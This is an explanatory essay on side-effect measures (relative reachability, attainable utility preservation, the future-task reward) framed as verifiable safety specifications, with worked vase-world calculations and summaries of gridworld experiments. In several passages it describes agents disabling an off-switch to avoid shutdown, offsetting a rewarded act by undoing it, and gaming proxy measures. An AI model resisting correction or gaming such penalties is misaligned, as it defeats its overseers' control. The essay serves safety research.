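# Relative reachability, attainable utility and future-task measures as verifiable specifications for preserving options

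## What does it mean to verify that an AI system keeps options open?

In AI safety, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to its environment and that its task did not require. Many side effects are trivial and others can be undone, but the worrying ones permanently remove options, as when a system deletes a file that has no backup. Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the future-task reward measure side effects by comparing the states of the world, or the goals, that remain attainable after the system acts with those that would have been attainable otherwise. These measures were designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Verification would instead treat such a measure as a property to prove about the finished system, relative to a stated model of the world.

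### The vase and the omelette

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, an agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and will break a vase if it takes the shortest path. In the other, the agent must break eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but the agent can avoid breaking the vase by taking a slightly longer route, while it can't make the omelette without breaking eggs. People want an agent that spares the vase and breaks the eggs, but a reward for reaching B includes nothing about vases. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) draw the general point from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues: an objective that covers one aspect of the environment may leave the agent indifferent to the rest, so that it causes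 major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

Designers could list the effects an agent must avoid, and Krakovna and colleagues allow that this can be enough for an agent in a narrow set of environments. Elsewhere, someone would have to foresee each harmful effect, such as breaking a vase or a lamp, and do it again for the next house. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state is too strict, because it would forbid making an omelette even for someone who wanted one. The rule is also too coarse, because once one vase is broken the starting state can't be restored, and breaking ninety-nine more counts as no worse.

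Turner and colleagues add a reason for caring about options. They treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, watch the agent, and correct their mistakes. A factory robot with a badly written reward might break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterward would not restore it. Since the designers do not yet know the correct reward function, the agent should stay able to pursue many. This assumes that an agent's ability to achieve one goal rises and falls with its ability to achieve others. The assumption seems plausible for the vase, whose loss hurts every goal that involves vases, but whether it holds is an empirical question.

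The agents in both papers moved around small grids. Language models that use tools now face the same problem in ordinary business software. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) lists deleting a database and wiring a payment as irreversible actions, and aims to bound the probability that an agent takes one before its task ends. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the concern to relative reachability. According to the same paper, researchers have mostly addressed it for language-model agents at evaluation time, for instance by having a second language model simulate the real tools. Bounding the probability of irreversible actions requires a way to tell which actions are irreversible. This is easy for a payment, but it is most of the difficulty for a robot in a stranger's house. Measures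 of lost options are an attempt to calculate which actions are irreversible instead of listing them.

### States, values and reachability

The calculation takes place in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both assume that one of the actions is a no-op, or doing nothing. An MDP is an explicit world model if someone has written out its states and probabilities in a form that a program can compute with. A policy is a rule by which the agent chooses its actions.

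Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps counts as 0.9³, or 0.729. The optimal value of a state *s* for a reward function *r* is the highest expected total of such discounted rewards that any policy can obtain from *s*:

V(s; r) = max over policies of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

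Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E denotes expected value. Turner and colleagues call this quantity attainable utility. A state has one optimal value for each reward function. A room with a broken vase may be worth nothing under a function that rewards having flowers in the vase, while the same room has lost no value under one that rewards arriving at B.

Discounted reachability is the special case in which the goal is simply to get to a particular state. If N is the number of steps a policy needs to get from state *x* to state *y*, then

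R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

The result is 1 if the agent is already in *y*, 0 if no policy ever gets there, and something in between otherwise. It is an expected value, so it accounts for chance. Suppose the vase has toppled over unbroken, and each attempt to set it upright takes one step and succeeds half the time. After a failed attempt the agent is where it started, so the reachability R of the upright vase must satisfy R = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × R), which gives R = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Without discounting (γ = 1), reachability is the probability that the agent ever gets to *y* under the best policy. In this example that is 1, since an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. Delay therefore lowers reachability only when there is discounting, whereas making *y* less likely or impossible to reach lowers it in either case.

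Both formulas take a maximum over all policies, so they measure the best the agent could do from a state, regardless of how it actually behaves. A careful robot and a clumsy one with the same body have identical reachabilities from any given state, even though they bring about different states.

### The framework of guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI and others examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. The paper proposes a general scheme for proving properties of AI systems instead, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

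The world model describes how the system's actions change the world. For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary MDP, so that it can represent what the modellers do not know. If a person might or might not steady a wobbling vase, the model can include both behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and a proof then has to hold for each. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much where feasible.

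The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, such as the probability that the policy causes an accident. The scale is bounded so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and then gain nothing by optimising further. Reachability fits this format because it already lies between 0 and 1. Attainable utility needs rescaling because its size depends on the units of the reward.

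The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates the specified number and returns a range of possible values. The system passes if that range lies within a permissible set that someone has chosen. The verifier also supplies a certificate, which is evidence that other people can check without repeating the search that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 9, for example, gives a sound bound, meaning a proven upper limit on the true probability of failure in the model. Ordinary test suites rank near the bottom of the scale.

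Dalrymple and colleagues do not name side effects or irreversible change as a specification. Their paper uses "side effect" only in the programming sense, in an example about translating code. In their household robot example, the specification requires that the robot carry out its tasks and that no human come to harm, which would not stop it from breaking a vase. They do discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety if satisfied, such as a requirement that the system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. They also mention that a specification could take the form of inequalities between reachability probabilities. A limit on lost options could take that form, but it would not be conservative, because an agent can hurt somebody without making any state unreachable.

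The closest match is a definition of harm in an appendix. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. With invented utilities of 1 for arriving with the vase intact, 0.5 for arriving with it broken, and 0.8 for the default, walking straight ahead counts as harm, because 0.5 is below the default and the detour would have given 1. If the finished omelette is worth 1, breaking the eggs for it is not harm. The definition classifies both cases correctly, but it requires someone to have specified what a broken vase is worth, and measures of lost options are meant for situations in which nobody has done so.

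Later statements of the programme come somewhat closer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, and proposes building verifiable world models to reason precisely about an AI's potential impacts. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives an example specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. Several side-effect measures also compare against inaction. The specification still needs a separate definition of harm.

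### Computing the measure, checking the policy, choosing the limit

The claim that a verifier has shown a system to keep options open conflates questions that can have different answers. One is whether the verifier can compute the measure in the model at all. This depends on the states, the probabilities and the chosen goals, not on any particular agent. The calculation fits on a page when there are only a handful of states, as with the toppled vase, but it may not finish for a model of a warehouse.

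A verifier can also check whether a given policy keeps the loss within a limit. Suppose a delivery robot squeezes past the vase ten times a day, and in the world model each pass breaks it with probability 0.01. The chance that the intact vase has become unreachable by evening is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, so the policy meets a limit of 0.1. Now suppose the modellers know only that the probability is the same on every pass and lies between 0.005 and 0.02. The daily risk is then between about 0.049 and 0.183, so the verifier can certify a limit of 0.2 but not 0.1, although the policy may well meet the lower limit. How well these figures apply to a real corridor depends on how well the model describes it.

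No calculation in the model can settle whether 0.1 was the right limit. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They also warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in normal circumstances can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy. Option measures have a more immediate problem with ordinary acts such as making an omelette. A policy that makes one is certain to put the unbroken eggs out of reach, so it fails any limit below 1 on the probability of losing them, and the verifier rejects it for the same reason it would reject a policy that breaks the vase.

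Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a constraint because of this difficulty. Their agent receives its task reward minus a weighted score for side effects. The small gain from a shortcut through the vase is less than the penalty, while the large reward for an omelette exceeds it, so the task reward distinguishes the two cases. A specification that only limits the side-effect score cannot use the task reward to distinguish them.

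The choice also explains why the original papers contain so little that a verifier could use. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on small grids for 10,000 episodes, tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300, and kept for each combination the weight with the best average performance at the end. This is evidence that some weight produces good behaviour in those grids, but it doesn't limit how many options a trained agent might destroy. Their program also estimated reachability from the transitions the agent had encountered, treating different states as unreachable from one another until it found a path. These estimates can be too low, so the difference between two of them can be too high or too low.

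Turner and colleagues state a theorem that the values their agent learns converge with probability 1. But the agent can converge on a policy that gives up a great deal of attainable utility if the task reward is high enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP by adjusting the penalty weight during operation instead of fixing it, which yields formal guarantees on the rate of violations. To compute relative reachability exactly, Krakovna and colleagues needed the reachability of every state from every other, and they judged this intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. They suggested using a set of representative states instead.

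## How do the three measures score a lost option?

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward differ in what they count as an option and in whether they give gaining one as much weight as losing one. A world with five states is small enough to calculate every score by hand.

### The five-state vase world

An agent has to cross a room with a vase in the way. In state A the agent is at the start, in C it is on the detour around the vase, and in B it is at the goal, with the vase intact in all three. In states a and b the vase is broken, and the agent is at the start in a and at the goal in b.

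From A the agent can walk straight through the vase to the goal, which leads to b, or step onto the detour at C. From C it can turn back to A or go on to B. From B it can return to C, or walk back through the vase to a. Once the vase is broken, the agent moves freely between a and b, and no move mends the vase. The agent can also do nothing in any state, and then nothing changes. (The model omits a sixth state, on the detour with the vase broken, to keep the sums short.)

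The moves involve no chance, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the reachability R(x; y) is 0.9 raised to the smallest number of steps from *x* to *y*:

| From | to A | to C | to B | to a | to b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.884 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.884 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.884 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
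| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.38 |

### Unreachability and relative reachability

Each measure compares the agent's current state with a baseline state. Except where noted, the baseline below is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing at its last step. In the vase world, that is the state it just left.

Krakovna and colleagues begin with a simple measure, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. If *s* is the current state and *s′* the baseline,

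unreachability = 1 − R(s; s′)

Walking through the vase scores 1, because A is unreachable from b. Each step of the detour scores 0.1, because one step undoes it. The problem is that every irreversible act gets the maximum score of 1. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, which is quicker, or to the right, where it remains movable. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back from the right ends up on the other side of it. The agent pushed the box into the corner under the unreachability penalty, whatever the baseline, and to the right under relative reachability.

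Relative reachability asks about every state instead of only the baseline:

relative reachability = (1/|S|) × Σ over states x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states. When the agent goes from A to b, the reachability of A falls from 1 to 0, that of C from 0.9 to 0 and that of B from 0.81 to 0. The states a and b become easier to reach, but the maximum sets those gains to zero. The losses add up to 2.71, and dividing by five gives a penalty of 0.542. On the first step of the detour, A falls from 1 to 0.9 and b from 0.9 to 0.81, for a penalty of 0.19/5 = 0.038. The second step has the same penalty because A and C become harder to reach. Without discounting, the penalty is 3/5 for breaking the vase, because three of the five states become unreachable, and 0 for the detour. The detour's penalty therefore comes entirely from discounting, even though the movement is harmless.

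How these scores affect the agent's choice depends on the penalty weight β, which sets how much they count against the task reward. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, once. The direct route is then worth 1 − 0.542β. The detour is worth 0.9 − 0.072β, because the reward and the second penalty both come a step later. The agent takes the detour if β is between about 0.21 and 12.5. If β is lower, the agent breaks the vase, and if β is higher, it never leaves A. Of the eight weights that Krakovna and colleagues tried on their grids, four (0.3, 1, 3 and 10) would produce the right behaviour here.

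Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from many, but each further break adds a smaller penalty. Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases and four states, one for each combination of broken and intact. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so without discounting the penalty is 1/2. Breaking the other afterwards adds only 1/4. With more vases, each break still halves the number of reachable states, so the *k*th broken vase adds 1/2ᵏ, and the tenth out of a hundred adds less than a thousandth. An agent that has already broken nine vases therefore has almost no reason to spare the tenth. Unreachability would still give a penalty of 1 for breaking it, because the baseline here is the state just before each break.

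The average also gives every state the same weight. In the vase world, each of the two states with a broken vase counts as much as each of the three with an intact one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. They also point out that discounted reachability accounts only for the time it takes to reach a state, so a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9 even if that step incurs a large negative reward.

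In a large world, insisting on exact states would make almost everything irreversible, because the agent can rarely put every object back precisely where it was. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give a variant that accepts similar states. It replaces reaching *x* with a reward of e^(−δ) at every step, where δ is a distance between the agent's current state and *x*:

similarity-based reachability = max over policies of Σ over t of (1 − γ) γᵗ E[ e^(−δ(sₜ, x)) ]

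Suppose someone judges state a to be half as good as A (e^(−δ) = 0.5) and b to be no substitute for A. The agent can get from b to a in one step and stay there, so the reachability of A from b becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0. This reduces the loss from breaking the vase by an amount that depends on how closely someone judges a broken vase to resemble an intact one.

### Attainable utility preservation

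AUP replaces the states with reward functions, which can express goals that no single state captures. For example, the auxiliary reward "vase intact" gives a reward of 1 for every step in A, C or B, and "at the goal" gives 1 for every step in B or b. An endless stream of 1s is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The optimal value of "vase intact" is therefore 10 at A and 0 at b. The optimal value of "at the goal" is 9 at A, because the agent reaches the goal one step later, and 10 at b. Breaking the vase lowers the first value by 10 and raises the second by 1.

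Turner and colleagues define the penalty for actions instead of states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward that the agent collects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and from then on acts optimally for auxiliary reward *i*. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

scale(s) = Σ over i of Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where λ is the penalty weight. For "vase intact", walking through the vase from A is worth 1 (the payment for the current step) and doing nothing is worth 10. For "at the goal" the two figures are 9 and 8.1. The penalty is 9 + 0.9 = 9.9, the scale is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1, and the ratio is 0.547. That this is so close to the 0.542 of relative reachability is a coincidence. With "vase intact" as the only auxiliary reward, the ratio would be 0.9.

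AUP gives the first step of the detour no penalty, because C is exactly as good as A for both rewards. It penalizes the second step by 0.9/18.1, or 0.050, because that step brings the agent closer to what the "at the goal" reward favors, which is the agent's task.

Dividing by the scale makes the units of the rewards irrelevant, because doubling both auxiliary rewards doubles both the penalty and the scale. But adding a constant to the rewards does change the ratio. If both rewards are 1 higher at every step in every state, each Q rises by 10, the penalty is still 9.9, and the scale becomes 38.1. The ratio drops to 0.26, although the original and shifted rewards rank all policies identically. A verifier with a limit of 0.3 would reject the agent that breaks the vase under the original rewards and pass the same agent under the shifted ones. Turner and colleagues prove that such a shift doesn't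 change the ratio if the scale is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for a mild action chosen for comparison. Anyone who wants to certify AUP would do better to use that version. Otherwise, they would have to fix the zero point of each reward in the specification.

The scale must also be positive, which fails at b if "vase intact" is the only auxiliary reward. When the rewards are never negative and an action makes all of them unattainable from the next step on, the ratio is at most 1. In Turner and colleagues' grids, it was exactly 1 when the agent ended an episode by reaching the goal, so agents with λ above 1 never finished the task. In a later paper, Turner and two co-authors divide by the number of auxiliary rewards instead, which gives 4.95 for the broken vase, so the same λ gives quite different penalties in the two papers.

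### The future-task reward

A side effect matters, on the account that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, develop, because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. They give the agent a bonus for remaining able to do it:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ over tasks i of F(i) × Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[ γ^Nᵢ(s) ]

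Each future task is to reach some goal state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best policy for task *i* needs from *s*. F(i) is the probability of task *i*, which is the same for every goal state in the paper, and β is again a weight. D is 1 once the current task has ended. Before then it is 1 − γ, because the paper treats the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

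Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of the goal state. Ignoring β and D, the bonus in the vase world is therefore the average in the table's last column, which is 0.884 at A and 0.38 at b. If F puts all its probability on the starting state, the bonus rewards only the ability to return to that state.

This simple version pays the agent for preventing anything that would make a task impossible, including things it has no business preventing. If a person is about to eat a dish of food, the agent can protect future tasks that involve the food by taking it away. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent and the reference agent both set out for the goal state of the future task. Whichever arrives first waits there, and the reward comes only when both have arrived:

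Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[ γ^max( Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′) ) ]

The agent thus gets no credit for a task that would have been impossible by default, and none for being quicker than the default.

At A, with the reference agent also at A, the average is still 0.884. If the agent has gone to b, it can no longer reach A, C or B. It is already at b and could reach a in one step, but it has to wait for the reference agent, which needs one step to reach b and two to reach a. The average is (0.9 + 0.81)/5 = 0.342, which is 0.542 less than at A, the same loss that relative reachability gives.

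The match follows from a short argument. In a deterministic world, let *n* and *n′* be the numbers of steps that the agent and the reference agent need to reach the goal state. Since γ is below 1, more steps mean a smaller number, so γ^max(n, n′) is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The term for this state in relative reachability is

max( γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0 ) = γⁿ′ − min( γⁿ, γⁿ′ )

The agent cannot affect γⁿ′, which depends only on the reference agent, so raising the future-task value is equivalent to lowering relative reachability if both use the same baseline and weights. In a deterministic model, a verifier then needs to compute only one of them. However, the papers use different baselines. When the agent has taken the detour to B, the reference agent is still at A, and the loss is 0.056 instead of the 0.038 from comparing B with C.

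The equivalence fails when outcomes depend on chance. In the vase example, the agent can set a toppled vase upright with probability one half at each attempt, so the upright vase has a reachability of about 0.82. Suppose that the vase is toppled both in the agent's world and in the reference agent's. Relative reachability is 0, since the two are in the same state. But the future-task formula treats the two agents' arrival times as independent and multiplies their probabilities, and the reward comes only when both have arrived. For the task of having the vase upright, the value is 0.765. If the agent has already set its vase upright, it only has to wait for the reference agent, and the value rises to 0.82. So for this task the future-task measure rewards the agent for departing from the default, whereas relative reachability does not.

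Krakovna and colleagues prove only for deterministic worlds that the default policy is optimal when there is no task reward. For the stochastic case, they imagine a person who walks into the room and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase in the others. They propose fixing the random seed so that the agent and the default face the same random events, but doubt that this is possible outside a simulator. An explicit world model doesn't automatically solve the problem, because transition probabilities give the chance of each outcome after each action, but not which outcome of one action corresponds to which outcome of another under the same random events. The modellers would have to add that information.

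### Value differences, with or without the gains

Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, bring relative reachability and attainable utility under one formula:

d(s; s′) = Σ over x of wₓ × f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

Each *x* is a source of value (a state to reach or a reward to collect), Vₓ is the best the agent can do for it, and wₓ is its weight. The function *f* either keeps decreases and turns increases into zero, or takes the absolute value and counts both. Unreachability fits the formula too if the baseline state is the only source of value, and so does the future-task reward in deterministic worlds. The choice of *f* is independent of the rest, so relative reachability can count increases and AUP can ignore them. The table gives the scores in the vase world, with AUP divided by its scale:

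| Measure | Changes counted | A to b | A to C | C to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | decreases | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relative reachability | decreases | 0.542 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Relative reachability | both | 0.580 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Relative reachability, no discounting | decreases | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| AUP | both | 0.547 | 0 | 0.050 |
| AUP | decreases | 0.497 | 0 | 0 |

Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of AUP, which is nearly right. AUP can be given one auxiliary reward per state, equal to 1 for each step the agent spends there. In the vase world the agent can stay wherever it is, so each optimal value is then ten times the corresponding reachability, and the average decrease for the broken vase is 5.42 instead of 0.542. In a world where the agent can pass through a state repeatedly but not stay in it, every visit would add to the value, and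 the two measures would no longer be proportional. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add the condition that a state cannot be reached twice in an episode.

Turner and colleagues use the case of an agent about to be shut down to explain why a measure should penalise increases, even though it seems odd to object to an agent becoming more able to do what people want. If the agent does nothing, it will be off and unable to pursue anything. Disabling the off-switch greatly increases its attainable utility relative to that baseline, and a measure that counts only decreases does not penalise this. In their test of this case, the agent with full AUP left the switch alone, while relative reachability and a version of AUP that counted only decreases both failed. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of *f* in that environment when they used the inaction baseline. They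 note that the difference disappears in another environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending, so the result depends on how the modeller represents being switched off.

The off-switch is unusual because acting can greatly increase the agent's attainable utility. In a deterministic world where nothing changes by itself, an agent can gain little by acting, because it could already have taken the same action on its way to the goal. If rewards are never negative, a single step can raise an optimal value by at most (1 − γ) times the new value. The rise from 9 to 10 on reaching the goal is the largest possible for a reward of at most 1 per step. Large gains arise when doing nothing would have lost the option, as with shutdown, or from luck. Counting increases therefore mostly penalises the agent for escaping something that would have happened to it. It also penalises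 improvements people want, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

More recent measures vary the same ingredients. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to an agent that can't see the whole state and holds a probability distribution over the possibilities. The one-step version averages the absolute changes in the expected values of *k* auxiliary functions, each between 0 and 1:

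belief-based penalty = (1/k) × Σ over i of | E before[uᵢ] − E after[uᵢ] |

One of the functions can indicate whether the off-switch works. The result lies between 0 and 1 without scaling, which suits a verifier. But the measure takes the expectation before the absolute value, so a gain in one possible state can cancel a loss in another.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, drop the baseline and measure what people can attain instead of what the agent can. For each goal, they take the discounted probability that a person attains it, given a model of how people behave, and call this a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. They then raise each probability to a power above 1 (they favour 2), add the results, and take the logarithm to base 2. If a person moved about in the vase world instead of the agent, always taking the shortest route,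 this would give 1.98 bits at A and 0.86 at b. Squaring favours reliable options. One certain goal adds 1 to the sum and two goals with a chance of one half each add 0.5 in total, whereas relative reachability treats the two cases as equal.

### A derivation from goals revealed later

The formulas so far make a plausible intuition precise, but they do not explain why an agent that serves its designers well should care about an average over states or rewards. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give a reason. They describe a game that a good agent would solve by keeping options open.

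A human and an assistant take part in the game. The human knows the true reward function, and the assistant knows only a probability distribution over the candidates. At some random time *t* the human reveals the true reward, and until then the assistant has no way to learn about it. Afterwards the best the assistant can do is follow an optimal policy for the revealed reward. The open question is how it should behave while it waits. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that its expected return is

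E[ Σ over steps i before t of γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ]

where R̄(s) is the average reward of a state over all the candidates and V̄(s) is the average optimal value. The first term is what the assistant can expect to earn in ignorance. The second is its ability, at the moment of revelation, to do well at whatever the goal turns out to be.

Their theorem expresses the second term through POWER, defined in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) as the average optimal value without the current step's reward, rescaled by (1 − γ)/γ. If the vase world has five equally likely candidate rewards, each giving 1 per step in a single state, POWER is 0.96 at A and 0.4 at b. Every state then has the same average reward, so the assistant would gain nothing by breaking the vase and would lose a lot.

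The theorem becomes easier to use if the revelation has the same probability *p* at every step. The waiting assistant then faces an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. This helps a verifier, since standard algorithms solve MDPs efficiently, while problems with hidden information are in general far harder.

In a slightly richer example, the designers give "at the goal" a probability of one half of being the true reward, and divide the other half equally among the five single-state rewards. The average reward is now 0.6 at B and at b, and 0.1 everywhere else. An assistant that will never learn more should break the vase, because b has the same average reward as B and is one step closer. But the average optimal value is 9.42 at B and only 6.9 at b. Under R′, the advantage of the detour is proportional to 2.07p − 0.05, which is positive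 if *p* is above about 0.024. The assistant should spare the vase if it expects the revelation within about 41 steps, and break it if it expects to wait longer. So the theorem supports a preference for preserving options, but the strength of that preference depends on when correction will come, and the vase isn't protected absolutely.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also rewrite the objective so that it resembles AUP:

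R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) × ( V̄ under doing nothing − V̄(sᵢ) )

The fraction p/(1 − p) acts as the penalty weight. It is 1 if the assistant expects the revelation after two steps, and 0.01 if it expects it after 101. But the resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the term for doing nothing is the same whatever the assistant does and so only subtracts a constant. Replacing it with the term for any other policy, even an absurd one, would not change the best behaviour. The difference also keeps its sign, so the assistant gets credit for increasing its options, whereas relative reachability ignores increases and AUP penalises them. A baseline affects behaviour only if *f* treats gains and losses differently, and the theorem provides no reason for it to do so.

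Turner and his co-authors write that they have not derived any existing method as a solution of the game, and that the choice of baseline and of *f* "remains more of an art than a science". Dropping the absolute value from AUP made no difference to the policies in their two small grids. Someone who accepts the game as a description of the problem should arguably certify the average optimal value of the states an agent brings about, without a baseline. But the game assumes that the time of the revelation does not depend on the assistant's actions. An assistant in this game therefore cannot disable an off-switch or hide from the person who wants to correct it, and Turner and his co-authors introduced the absolute value for those cases.

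## What is the agent's effect compared with?

A baseline separates the agent's own effects from what would have happened anyway, such as a person finishing a meal. The game in which the goal is revealed later gives no reason to use a baseline.

Most of the literature compares the agent's effect with one of three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the world would be in if the agent had behaved as it did until its last step and then done nothing. Turner and colleagues match each baseline to an assumption about why the world suits people's goals. The starting-state baseline fits the assumption that the world was in good order at the start. The initial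 inaction baseline fits the assumption that processes already under way will put it in good order. The stepwise inaction baseline fits the assumption that such processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

### Interference and offsetting

In the vase world nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the starting-state and initial inaction baselines are both A. They differ if a child runs through the room just after the start and breaks the vase unless the agent gets in the way. Suppose the agent ends up back at the start either way and nothing else changes by itself. If the agent lets the child pass, the world is in state a, and relative reachability with the starting-state baseline gives a penalty of 0.542. If the agent stops the child, the penalty is 0. The agent therefore has a reason to stop the child even if this has nothing to do with its task. Krakovna and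 colleagues call this interference. It might be welcome here, but the same incentive would lead an agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it.

The initial inaction baseline removes this incentive. The baseline state is now a, so the agent receives no penalty for letting the child pass. Stopping the child carries a penalty of 0.038 because state a has become harder to reach.

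However, suppose that saving the vase is the task, and that the agent receives a single reward for it. An intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the penalties add up to 0.38. If the agent instead walks through the vase and returns to the start, it receives a penalty of 0.02 on the way and none after that. So the agent saves the vase, collects the reward and then breaks the vase, which is called offsetting. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back, so that it falls off the end and breaks.

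Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent has no such incentive. Once it has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so breaking it incurs the full penalty of 0.542. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, and the agent is penalized only once for each action. The baseline's weakness is that an effect the agent has already set in motion becomes part of the next baseline, and inaction rollouts only partly correct this.

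### What the gridworld experiments found

The 2018 paper tests these incentives in three small grids. In Sushi, the agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal, and a route that takes the dish off the belt is as long as one that leaves it alone. In Vase, the agent receives 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode continues for 20 steps. In Box, the agent can push a box into a corner or to the right.

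The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds, and used a perfect model to find out what doing nothing would have led to. The table lists the grids in which each combination failed:

| Measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
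| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | Sushi | none | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, both directions | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Sushi | Vase (sometimes) | none |
| Attainable utility, both directions | Sushi | Vase | none |

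Since they kept only the best of the eight penalty weights for each combination, a failure means that none of the eight worked.

Changing the baseline can't fix the failures in Box, because they come from the unreachability measure, which doesn't distinguish small irreversible effects from large ones. Unreachability passes Sushi only because the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's route.

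Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting even with the initial inaction baseline, if it counts only decreases in reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this measure doesn't penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five grids. The side effects to avoid were pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling an off-switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on the belt (Offset) and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). AUP used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The Standard agent uses Q-learning without a penalty, and model-free AUP learns without a model of the world. The other agents plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

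| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, initial inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
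| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

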